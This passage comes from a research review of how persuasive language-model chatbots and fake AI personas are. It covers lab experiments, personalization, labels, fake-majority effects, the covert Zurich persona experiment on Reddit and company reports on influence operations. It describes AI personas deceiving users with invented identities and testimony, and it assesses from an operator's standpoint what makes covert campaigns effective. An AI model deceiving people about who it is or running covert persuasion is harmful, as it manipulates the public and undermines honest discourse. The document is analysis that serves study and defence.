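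The two follow-ups suggest that an effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. If people lost 60 per cent of the remaining effect every month, even a 13-point shift would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, yet 1.9 points remained. The experiments used different models and issues, so the exact course of the decline is uncertain. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain the remaining 1.9 points, since few people would remember after ten months which answer the researchers had wanted.

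These retention rates compare well with those of human campaigns, whose early effects had largely disappeared by the later surveys. However, most of the evidence on human campaigns concerns candidates, while the chatbot follow-ups concern policies, on which people may have heard no opposing arguments in the meantime. In either case, a conversation in the last week of a campaign would have several times as much effect by the time of the vote as one held the previous winter. An automated persona could also talk to the same person repeatedly, but it is unknown whether the effects would add up or only restore what had faded, because the follow-ups measured only how much of the original effect remained.

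### One message at a time

Most personas post and do not converse. The closest evidence for them comes from experiments in which people read one short text.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, run on 4,829 Americans in late 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Model-written messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points, for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8 and for a group of four other policies by 3.2. Messages written by members of the public did about as well on the first two policies, raising support by 3.4 and 2.4 points. When people chose the best of five model-written messages, the effect on support for the smoking ban rose to 5 points, but the improvement could be due to chance.

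About 94 per cent of people who read a machine-written message about assault weapons thought a human had written it. They rated the supposed author as better informed, more logical and less angry than the real human authors, but less original. The messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the position they argued for. On the smoking and weapons bans, the effect was about 5 points larger among strong Democrats than among strong Republicans.

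A study of propaganda found a similar result. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write articles that made the same points as real covert propaganda by foreign states. About 24 per cent of Americans who had read nothing agreed with the claims, compared with about 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47 per cent of those who read the originals. The result is mainly of historical interest now, but it means that GPT-3 wrote well enough for a propagandist before ChatGPT existed.

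Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, including those by Bai and Goldstein. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 SD, a negligible difference. The results varied, though, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The researchers found that the model used, the subject and whether there was a conversation could together account for most of it. But with only 12 results, almost any three factors would appear to account for a lot.

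The meta-analysis covers papers found by May 2025, and its newest model is Claude 3.7. Its finding of no difference between models and people is therefore out of date for conversations, in which newer models are clearly more persuasive than people. The finding may still be right for single messages, because a short text gives a model little chance to use its speed or its supply of facts, which seem to be the source of its advantage.

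Newer models may also write more persuasive single messages than GPT-3 did. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 200 words from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points and 200 words from GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Those experiments covered different issues in a different country, so the newer models may not explain all of the increase over GPT-3.

In a recent study with contrary results, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 Americans texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Texts by GPT-4, an older model, had no more effect than neutral ones, but with about 167 people in each of five groups, the study could have missed an effect of 0.2 SD. Training a small open model on persuasive arguments increased the effect of its texts by 0.3 SD. Hackenburg and colleagues had found no gain from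 similar training, so it is unclear how much an operator should expect from it.

Even 200 words is much longer than most social media posts. A 280-character post fits about 45 words, enough for perhaps one claim and a slogan. Many people also scroll past posts without reading them, so the typical effect of a persona's post is probably well below the 2 to 7 points measured in the experiments.

### The dispute over personalization

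Many people expect personalization to be the greatest danger, partly because of Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm notorious for claims that it had swayed voters in 2016 with ads matched to their psychology. A language model could tailor messages this way for millions of people at little cost, and two well-known studies suggest that it would work.

Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants, on subjects such as exercise, the environment and donations to charity. Dalmiere and colleagues report that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the reader were significantly more influential than untailored ones. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of being the more persuasive side were 81.2 per cent higher than those of a human without such information. The often-reported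 figure that it won 64.4 per cent of the time is the same finding, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4 per cent.

The larger experiments found much smaller gains from personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested three methods. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age and party, and used such details to choose between possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

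The studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies make different comparisons. For their main result, Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 given personal information with a human who had none, so the difference includes any advantage GPT-4 would have over a human without that information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same model with and without personal information, which isolates the information's effect.

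Sample size probably explains more of the gap. According to Hölbling and colleagues' list of studies, each comparison between GPT-4 and humans in the debate experiment involved 300 people. With 150 on each side, the typical chance error is 0.115 SD, and a difference must be about twice that to count as significant. If answers have an SD of 25 points (an illustrative guess), that threshold is nearly 6 points. A study of this size cannot detect a gain of half a point, and it is likely to overestimate any gain it does detect.

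The small gain also makes sense if people mostly respond to the same arguments. Suppose an operator has two messages. The first moves half the audience by 9 points and the other half by 8, and the second does the reverse. Sending the messages at random moves people by 8.5 points on average, and sending each person the message that works better on them raises this only to 9. If each message instead moved its own half by 17 points and the other half not at all, the random average would still be 8.5, but matching would double it. The measured gain of 0.43 points is close to the 0.5-point gain in the first case. Better matching than the researchers achieved might gain more.

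In a conversation, a model also learns about the person as it goes along. Someone who objects that a policy costs too much will get an answer about cost, whether or not the model knew their age and party beforehand, so facts collected in advance may add little. Personalization might matter more for single messages, which give the model no replies to learn from, but Argyle and colleagues did not find a clear benefit there either.

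A newer kind of personalization uses signals that people do not know they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. When the model received these measurements, people moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the estimate is very uncertain. The model also had extra instructions to judge the person's state and adapt its tone, so the signals may not have caused the difference. An operator on a social network would not have these measurements.

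The evidence as a whole suggests that using personal data makes a model slightly more persuasive. An operator therefore loses little by not having such data, and rules that restrict it would do little to make a model less persuasive.

### What people believe about the source

Telling people that a machine wrote a message may not protect them from being persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read machine-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive.

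Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference. On average, people moved 9.7 points towards the message. This looks larger than in other studies of single messages, partly because the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views. The study also had no control group that saw no message, so some of the movement may come from answering the same question twice.

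The comparison between labels does not have that problem. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label probably did not remove more than about a fifth of the effect. However, the label described the model as an expert, and a plainer or more sceptical one might reduce the effect more. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

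Telling people that the source is biased against their side has more effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A stronger warning added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

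Without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger warning reduced this effect by 28 per cent, to 0.86 points, and the milder one reduced it by 23 per cent. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34 per cent of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the stronger one. Warned participants stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

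The warning may have reduced the model's effect by somewhat more than 28 per cent. The researchers selected people who had expressed a misconception, and some of them would have given a more moderate answer the second time even without a conversation. If this accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, the model's real effect was 1.00 point, and the warning removed 34 per cent of it.

The two studies are compatible, because readers learned only what kind of author wrote the text from the label, but learned whose side the author was on from the warning. Readers have little reason to reject an argument about college sports because a machine wrote it, but they have reason to distrust a political opponent. An operator therefore has more reason to hide whose side a persona is on than to hide that it is a machine. Exposure would still not remove the whole effect, since about two-thirds or more of it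 remained after the strongest warning, and RT changed the views of Americans who knew that the Russian government paid for it. A warning must also reach people before the message does, but platforms usually identify fake accounts after their posts have circulated.

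## Does it matter that many personas can pose as a majority?

A fake majority probably matters, but less than the most alarming accounts suggest. A few fake comments can change what readers think the public believes, and people feel more pressure to agree with several AI agents than with one. There is much less evidence that a fake majority changes people's own political views, and most of it comes from small groups in artificial settings.

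The experiments on language models described so far tested one message or one chatbot at a time. An operator with a thousand personas can also make an opinion seem widely shared when it isn't, which Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus".

### The argument and its evidence

The best-known version of the argument appeared in *Science* in January 2026, with 22 authors from psychology, computer science and other fields. It links several claims, some with much stronger evidence than others.

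| Premise | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One operator can run many personas with memories and different voices | Working programs that do this | Demonstration |
| Readers take the personas for people | Tests in which readers judged machine-written text | Experiment |
| Personas can join communities and win followers | Models of how content spreads through networks | Mostly simulation |
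| Readers treat the voices as independent and overestimate how many people agree | Studies of fake comments | Experiment |
| Readers move towards the apparent majority | Studies of group pressure, some with AI agents | Experiment, mostly without political stakes |
| People who disagree withdraw or keep quiet | A theory about fear of isolation | Conjecture, as applied to personas |
| The change lasts and spreads to people who never met a persona | Simulated populations and small-group games | Simulation and conjecture |

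The argument depends most on the claim that readers move towards the majority. Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens "update opinions according to peer norms more than evidence", but they cite no study for this in their main text. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the chatbot experiments, in which the most persuasive models were usually those that gave people the most information.

The article's claims are more cautious than much of the commentary on it. It describes the ways harm could occur as "conditional claims" that depend on platforms continuing to reward engagement over authenticity. It also mentions trends that could limit the harm, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news outlets.

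### Two reasons to follow a group

Psychologists distinguish two ways a group influences its members. Informational influence means treating other people's judgement as evidence. A traveller who picks the fuller of two restaurants assumes the diners know something about the food. Normative influence means conforming in order to fit in, as when someone laughs at a joke they didn't understand. Song, Tan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) that agreement within a group strengthens both.

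Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment is the classic demonstration of majority pressure. A volunteer answered simple visual questions aloud in a group whose other members were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 questions, the others all gave the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that volunteers made errors 2.8 per cent of the time against one opponent, 12.8 per cent against two and 33.3 per cent against three. Larger groups had no greater effect. In another version, a single ally who gave the right answer removed most of the pressure.

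If online discussions work the same way, a thousand personas in one thread would have little more effect than three. The operator would do better to spread them across hundreds of threads, so the main advantage of having many personas would be reaching more people.

Asch's volunteers could see the right answer, so many of those who went along with the group were probably trying to fit in. A reader who is unsure whether crime is rising has more reason to treat other people's agreement as evidence.

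### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement is good evidence only if people reached their views independently. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a local bridge is unsafe, and commenters are right about such things 60 per cent of the time. One comment calling the bridge unsafe makes the odds that it is unsafe 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Each further independent comment that agrees multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten of them give 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

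| What the ten comments really are | Odds that the bridge is unsafe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| One person's judgement, posted ten times | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| A line the operator would have posted whatever the facts | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A reader who mistakes the third case for the first becomes almost certain that the bridge is unsafe, despite having no evidence. Even a sceptic who starts out 90 per cent sure that the bridge is safe should end up more than 85 per cent sure that it isn't, if they take the ten comments for independent judgements.

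Real people are never fully independent, since neighbours read the same newspaper and talk to each other. A sensible reader therefore gives even a genuine crowd less weight than this calculation implies. Schroeder and colleagues worry that readers will find it harder to discount a fake crowd whose members have different histories and styles.

People seem to give agreement too much weight. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions about strangers, such as whether they earned more than $50,000 a year or would commit another crime. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time.

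Three advisers made participants more accurate than one did, but five were no better than three. If the advisers' errors were fully independent, a majority of three would be right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. But the advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Participants relied on the advisers too much when the advisers largely agreed, and a single dissenter reduced this overreliance.

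### Fake comments and silence

The most relevant political experiments concern astroturfing, the use of fake accounts or websites to make an opinion seem to have widespread public support. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed 2,353 people pro-Russian astroturfing comments on three issues and found that the comments could be persuasive.

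In a related experiment, Zerback and Töpfl found that only a few fake comments were enough to bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction, according to the University of Passau's *New article published: The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments*. They also tested three kinds of advance warning. The only one that worked refuted the same arguments that readers later met in the comments, and its effect was brief.

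These studies are good evidence that fake comments can mislead readers about public opinion. They are weaker evidence that the appearance of a majority changes readers' own opinions, because a comment also contains an argument, which may persuade readers regardless of how many people seem to agree with it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show everyone the same arguments and vary only how many people appear to be making them.

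A false majority could also affect what people are willing to say. In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are in the minority speak up less for fear of isolation. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, so more of them stay quiet.

For example, suppose that 100 users of a forum are evenly split on an issue, and 20 personas join one side. That side now has 70 of the 120 accounts, or 58 per cent. If 10 of its opponents then stop posting, it has 70 of the 110 still active, or 64 per cent, and the forum looks lopsided even though nobody has changed their mind.

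How often this would happen is uncertain. Many users post under false names and have little to fear from strangers, and people with strong views often speak up when outnumbered. Schroeder and colleagues also describe a more direct route, in which thousands of personas harass a journalist or politician until the person leaves public life. That seems plausible, since human mobs already do this, but it works by intimidation, so no one has to believe the mob is a majority.

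### One person against several AI agents

Three recent experiments adapted this kind of research to AI. Song and colleagues had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and one other social issue with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same however many agents presented them. The agents agreed with the participant on one issue and disagreed on the other.

When the agents disagreed with participants, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. The gap is about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But each group had only about 30 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22 points, and the difference was significant on only one of the two issues. Five agents had no more effect than three, much as in Asch's experiment, and some participants reacted by moving further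 from the agents' view.

The participants seem to have responded to social pressure. Only 3 per cent of those with one agent said they had felt pressure, compared with 12 per cent of those with three and 20 per cent of those with five. One compared the agents to a high school clique. But participants did not find a group of agents more informative than a single agent. Song and colleagues suggest this is because people see AI agents as products of the same system, and so treat agreement among them as repetition.

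Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied the pattern of agreement. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States chat with three agents in four rounds, once about a factual claim and once about a question of values. Participants reported their opinion before the first round and after each one. Chance decided which of three situations they faced:

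- all three agents opposed them throughout
- one agent opposed them and two supported them
- one agent opposed them at first, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds

On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant. But this measure counts movement in either direction, and some people became more committed to their original view. When the researchers took direction into account, the difference between united opposition and gradual switching was just short of statistical significance. On questions of values, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

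Participants who watched their supporters gradually change sides ended up more confident in their answers than those who faced a lone dissenter. Some seem to have taken the growing agreement as accumulating evidence, but others found the unexplained switching suspicious and resisted. Agents that sounded repetitive or scripted also made people suspect coordination, so an unconvincing fake majority may do its cause more harm than good.

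The third experiment compared a human crowd with a single AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 165 people. Some answered without outside influence, some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answer, and some heard that answer from what they believed was an AI system. The crowd had the most influence, but the AI came close when it added a sentence or two of reasoning. It had clearly less influence when it gave only its answer.

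One voice that gives a reason may therefore persuade people nearly as well as six that give none. The experiment did not test a crowd that also gives reasons, which an operator with language-model personas would have.

### Groups that mix people and AI

In a real community, personas would be scattered among human users. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* by putting AI agents into groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random and described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Members did not know who their partner was.

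| Share of AI agents | Number of agents | Final agreement, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 3 | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 8 | 23% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 15% lower |
| 75% | 18 | 4% higher |

With three agents, the group agreed more closely than people did on their own, and it largely described the shape in human ways. With eight or twelve, the people and the agents favored different descriptions. With eighteen, the group agreed again, but mostly on the agents' way of describing the shape. "Triangle" and "asymmetrical" replaced typical human words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The people in this group were also less satisfied with the final description than those in the three-agent group.

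The researchers also asked people how willing they would be to adopt descriptions from some of their partners. In groups where agents made up half the members or fewer, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought the partner was an AI. The six people in the group with eighteen agents did not show this reluctance.

Chen and colleagues overstate their results when they present them as evidence of when the synthetic consensus feared by Schroeder and colleagues becomes possible. The game rewarded people for matching their partners, and nobody had a prior opinion about the shape. The agents pulled the group in one direction because they all came from the same model and described things alike, not because they had a hidden aim. Each share of agents also seems to have been tested in only one group, since the 12.5 per cent condition had three agents in total. The odd dip in the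 middle may partly reflect who happened to be in those groups.

In a variation more relevant to propaganda, the researchers told the eight agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. The group agreed less overall, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final description. A campaign of stubborn personas might likewise divide a community more than it unites it.

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) hid the identity of the AI participants in a network of 25 positions. People read their neighbours' statements on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, chose one and rewrote it for the next round. After eight rounds, a half-AI network had less than half the variation in opinion of an all-human one, and no longer contained statements denying the link. But the researchers ran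 each of these networks only once. They also asked participants for the statement the group would most likely agree with, so the study shows how messages change as they are passed along and is only weak evidence of what anyone came to believe.

### Simulated publics

Simulations in which language models play both the citizens and the propagandists can cover far more accounts than an experiment with people. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the *Science* article, simulated campaigns in populations of up to 100,000 agents. The researchers choose the rule for how far each message moves a simulated citizen, and they state that the result "does not estimate real-world persuasion". Such a system is useful for testing detection methods, but not for measuring how easily real people are persuaded.

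*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) describes the simulation closest to this question. Groups of 12 simulated users saw the same number of hostile posts, from either one account or four. Spreading the posts over four accounts brought no reliable advantage. On a scale from −3 to +3, it added 0.06 points with smaller models and subtracted 0.04 with larger ones, and both figures could be due to chance. But each user saw only one hostile post per round, alongside four ordinary ones, so the hostile accounts never looked like a majority.

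Language models do not respond to groups as people do, which is a problem for even a well-designed simulation. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that models followed their peers more closely than humans did in group discussions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests, models gave in to a mistaken majority from their own group in about 14 per cent of trials. An ally from that group made almost no difference, whereas an ally made a large difference in Asch's experiment with people.

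Agents in other models accept the facts more readily than real people do. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the agents drifted towards the scientifically accurate answer unless the researchers gave them a bias towards their existing beliefs.

A simulation's instructions can also push agents to conform. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), about 65 per cent of responses in groups of ten went along with a false majority, but the prompt had told dissenting agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in". *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) looks for Noelle-Neumann's pattern among models, which have no social ties to lose. Simulations like these can suggest what to test on people, but should carry almost no weight in an estimate of how far a campaign would shift people's opinions.

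### From the laboratory to a real platform

A real campaign could have a larger effect than the experiments suggest if it hid its use of AI. Song and colleagues' participants knew that they were facing AI and did not treat its agreement as extra evidence. Users who mistook personas for separate people might well treat their agreement that way. Labeling a single policy message as AI-written made little difference. Exposing a fake crowd should matter more, because readers who learn that ten personas have the same source have good reason to treat them as one.

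Most other differences probably make a real campaign weaker. Agents made up at least an eighth of every mixed group in Chen and colleagues' study, while in 2016 the IRA produced about one in 1,800 of the tweets in Americans' timelines. An operator would need an enormous number of posts to make up an eighth of those on a whole platform, but might need only three comments to make up an eighth of those under a local news story.

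Real users also have allies. Asch's volunteers faced the group alone, but someone who reads a dozen comments attacking their party can usually find others defending it, and can ask friends or look at a poll. The operator would have to drown out these opposing views or find a place with few of them.

Political loyalty also weakens the influence of a fake majority. People want to fit in with their own side, so a crowd of apparent opponents may have little effect or push them further away. Personas can avoid this by posing as members of the reader's own party, as the IRA's fake activists tried to do. But they are most believable when they repeat what party members already think, which limits how much they can change anyone's opinion.

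Longer contact could make personas more or less persuasive. The experiments lasted minutes or hours, while a persona can spend months earning trust. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments published in 2018 by Centola and colleagues, in which a large enough committed minority overturned a human group's convention. Schroeder and colleagues rely on the same work for their claim that swarms could tip social norms. However, players have no personal stake in a game's convention, unlike a position on abortion or immigration. Months of contact also give users more chances to notice that something is wrong.

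A fake majority is therefore most likely to work in small communities, on questions of fact that readers can't easily check. It should have much less effect on the choice between two well-known candidates for president.

### What a field test would measure

A decisive test would take place in real online communities whose members had agreed to join a study that might include fake accounts. Researchers would randomly assign whole communities to conditions, because members talk to each other and an effect on one could spread to the rest. There would be at least four conditions:

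- no campaign
- a set of posts from one persona
- the same posts spread over ten personas
- the same ten personas, with a notice that one operator controls them

If the third condition shifted people's opinions more than the second, the appearance of a majority would matter in itself. If the two had the same effect, extra personas would be useful only for reaching more people. The fourth condition would show how much of the effect depends on secrecy.

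Researchers would need to record which posts each person saw. They should then ask separate questions about what people think others believe, what they believe themselves and whether they would say so in public. They should ask these questions straight away and again several months later. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* also proposes measuring trust in institutions, political participation, how widely corrections spread and whether people discuss online stories offline.

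Such a test would have to be large. A study needs about 2,450 people per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference on a scale from 0 to 100, when answers have an SD of 25 points. Members of the same community tend to have similar opinions, so each one adds less information than a person sampled independently would. If communities have 50 members and 5 per cent of the variation in opinion lies between communities (both illustrative figures), the study needs about 8,450 people, or 169 communities, per condition.

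Consent is also a problem because people who know that some accounts may be fake will be more suspicious than ordinary users. A platform that discovers a real network could avoid this by first hiding its posts from a random half of the affected communities, then comparing the two halves before removing the posts everywhere. No researcher would have to deceive anyone, but the platform would knowingly leave propaganda visible to the other half.

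## What have language-model personas achieved outside the laboratory?

Language-model personas have won arguments with people on at least one online forum, and AI has helped propagandists publish more. No one knows whether any of this has shifted public opinion. The companies that expose influence campaigns report what the operators produced and sometimes how far it spread, but not whether it changed anyone's views. Most of the campaigns they describe reached few people, and the exceptions got their audiences mainly from radio stations, news sites and other established outlets rather than from large numbers of fake accounts.

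### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to argue against it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) explains that a poster whose view has shifted replies to the successful comment with a "delta" (Δ). The forum therefore has a public record, rare among websites, of which comments changed somebody's mind.

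The forum's moderators later released the AI accounts' comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed them in *How Far Did They Go?*. The archive holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, typically about 226 words long. For each comment, the system wrote 16 possible replies, a language model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay.

The researchers compared three versions of the system. One wrote generic replies. Another guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts and tailored its reply accordingly. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all now well out of date.

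The AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, which cites New Scientist. This ratio can make success sound more common than it was. If, for example, 3 in every 100 human comments earned a delta, six times that rate would be 18 in 100, and the other 82 AI comments would still have failed.

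The personas relied heavily on invented identities and experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed an identity for the writer and 65 per cent appealed to first-hand experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the roles. Three-quarters of the comments also cited outside sources such as laws or research. In earlier studies of the forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. The personas combined the facts that worked well for chatbots in the laboratory with personal testimony, which a chatbot that admits to being a machine can't offer.

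### What the Reddit result is worth

The forum is an unusually easy place to change minds because its users ask strangers to contradict them, read the replies and publicly reward the good ones. On most social networks, people would probably ignore a 226-word rebuttal from a stranger. A delta also doesn't show how far the person moved or whether the change lasted, and some users may award one for a minor correction.

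The comparison with human commenters probably also favoured the AI. Each of its comments was the best of 16 drafts, while the human comments came from anyone who felt like replying, some of whom may have spent only a minute on it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the personas beat typical commenters than that they beat skilled ones. Some users also asked how the researchers could know that the accounts awarding deltas belonged to humans.

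The experiment drew severe ethical objections because the researchers had not asked for consent, had profiled users from their posting histories, and had broken the forum's rules. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The Coalition for Independent Technology Research also condemned it as unethical in Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised to the moderators for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received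 a warning.

The preprint is no longer available, and the main surviving account of the results is an extended abstract. The archive of comments does not record which version of the system wrote each comment, so outsiders can't use it to check whether personalization helped. The reported success rate is a good reason to run a better study, but it is too uncertain to use in estimating what a campaign could do.

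The experiment is stronger evidence that personas can pass as people. They argued for four months with users who enjoy finding flaws in arguments, and the moderators learned about them from the researchers' email.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI. With AI, the site produced more disinformation, and the breadth of what it published also changed.

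The researchers also ran a survey experiment with articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones. This agrees with the laboratory finding that GPT-3's propaganda articles were about as persuasive as human ones, but these articles came from a working operation.

AI therefore gave the site more articles of about the same persuasive power. That increases its influence only if more people read them. If a site doubles its output but keeps the same 10,000 visitors, each reading two articles, its articles are still read 20,000 times. The survey could not test whether readership grew, because its participants read the articles at the researchers' request. The before-and-after comparison may also reflect changes other than AI, since an operator who receives a bigger budget may adopt AI and expand in other ways at the same time.

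### OpenAI's cases of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 for severity and the Iranian one 4, and this was the first time it had reported campaigns it considered high-impact.

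The Russian operation targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its staff used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they also ran a fake research centre, but employees in Latin America seem to have written much of its material themselves, apparently without knowing whom they worked for.

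Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the most successful trick, which began in Peru. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

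Because of this public response, OpenAI considered the campaign the widest-reaching it had seen. The response shows that a forgery in Lima can end up in a political argument in Europe, but not that anyone changed their mind. The politician probably needed little persuading to attack Bandera's admirers. The trick also relied on impersonating an official body, which does not require thousands of personas. The operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so their own reports are a poor guide to their success.

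The Iranian operation used personas more directly, inventing seven journalists and using ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles by these writers in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. That figure is potential exposure at best, since few followers read any one article. At least one persona also posted in the community section of the American political site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review.

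The same operators generated social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies. The operators had similar writing tools for both tasks, so the difference in reach probably came from the outlets' existing audiences. OpenAI also found that, across these cases, stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did. In February 2026, it had linked the impact of a campaign by Rybar, a Russian network, largely to its accounts' reach and coordination, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

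AI still helped the Iranians write articles that legitimate outlets would accept. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that such an operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago.

### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. Anthropic rates most of them on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. Category 1 content is confined to one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider distribution and public exposure. The scale does not measure effects on opinion, and Anthropic reports no measured change in opinion for any of the nine operations.

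| Operation | Output | Reach that Anthropic observed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, personas and posts in at least six languages | Several platforms, including channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
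| One operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Matching videos on several channels, but no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| Operation directed by the United Arab Emirates | About 300 influencer accounts, fake human rights reports and draft UN testimony | Several platforms, with no confirmed effect on policy | 3 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement from real people | 2 |
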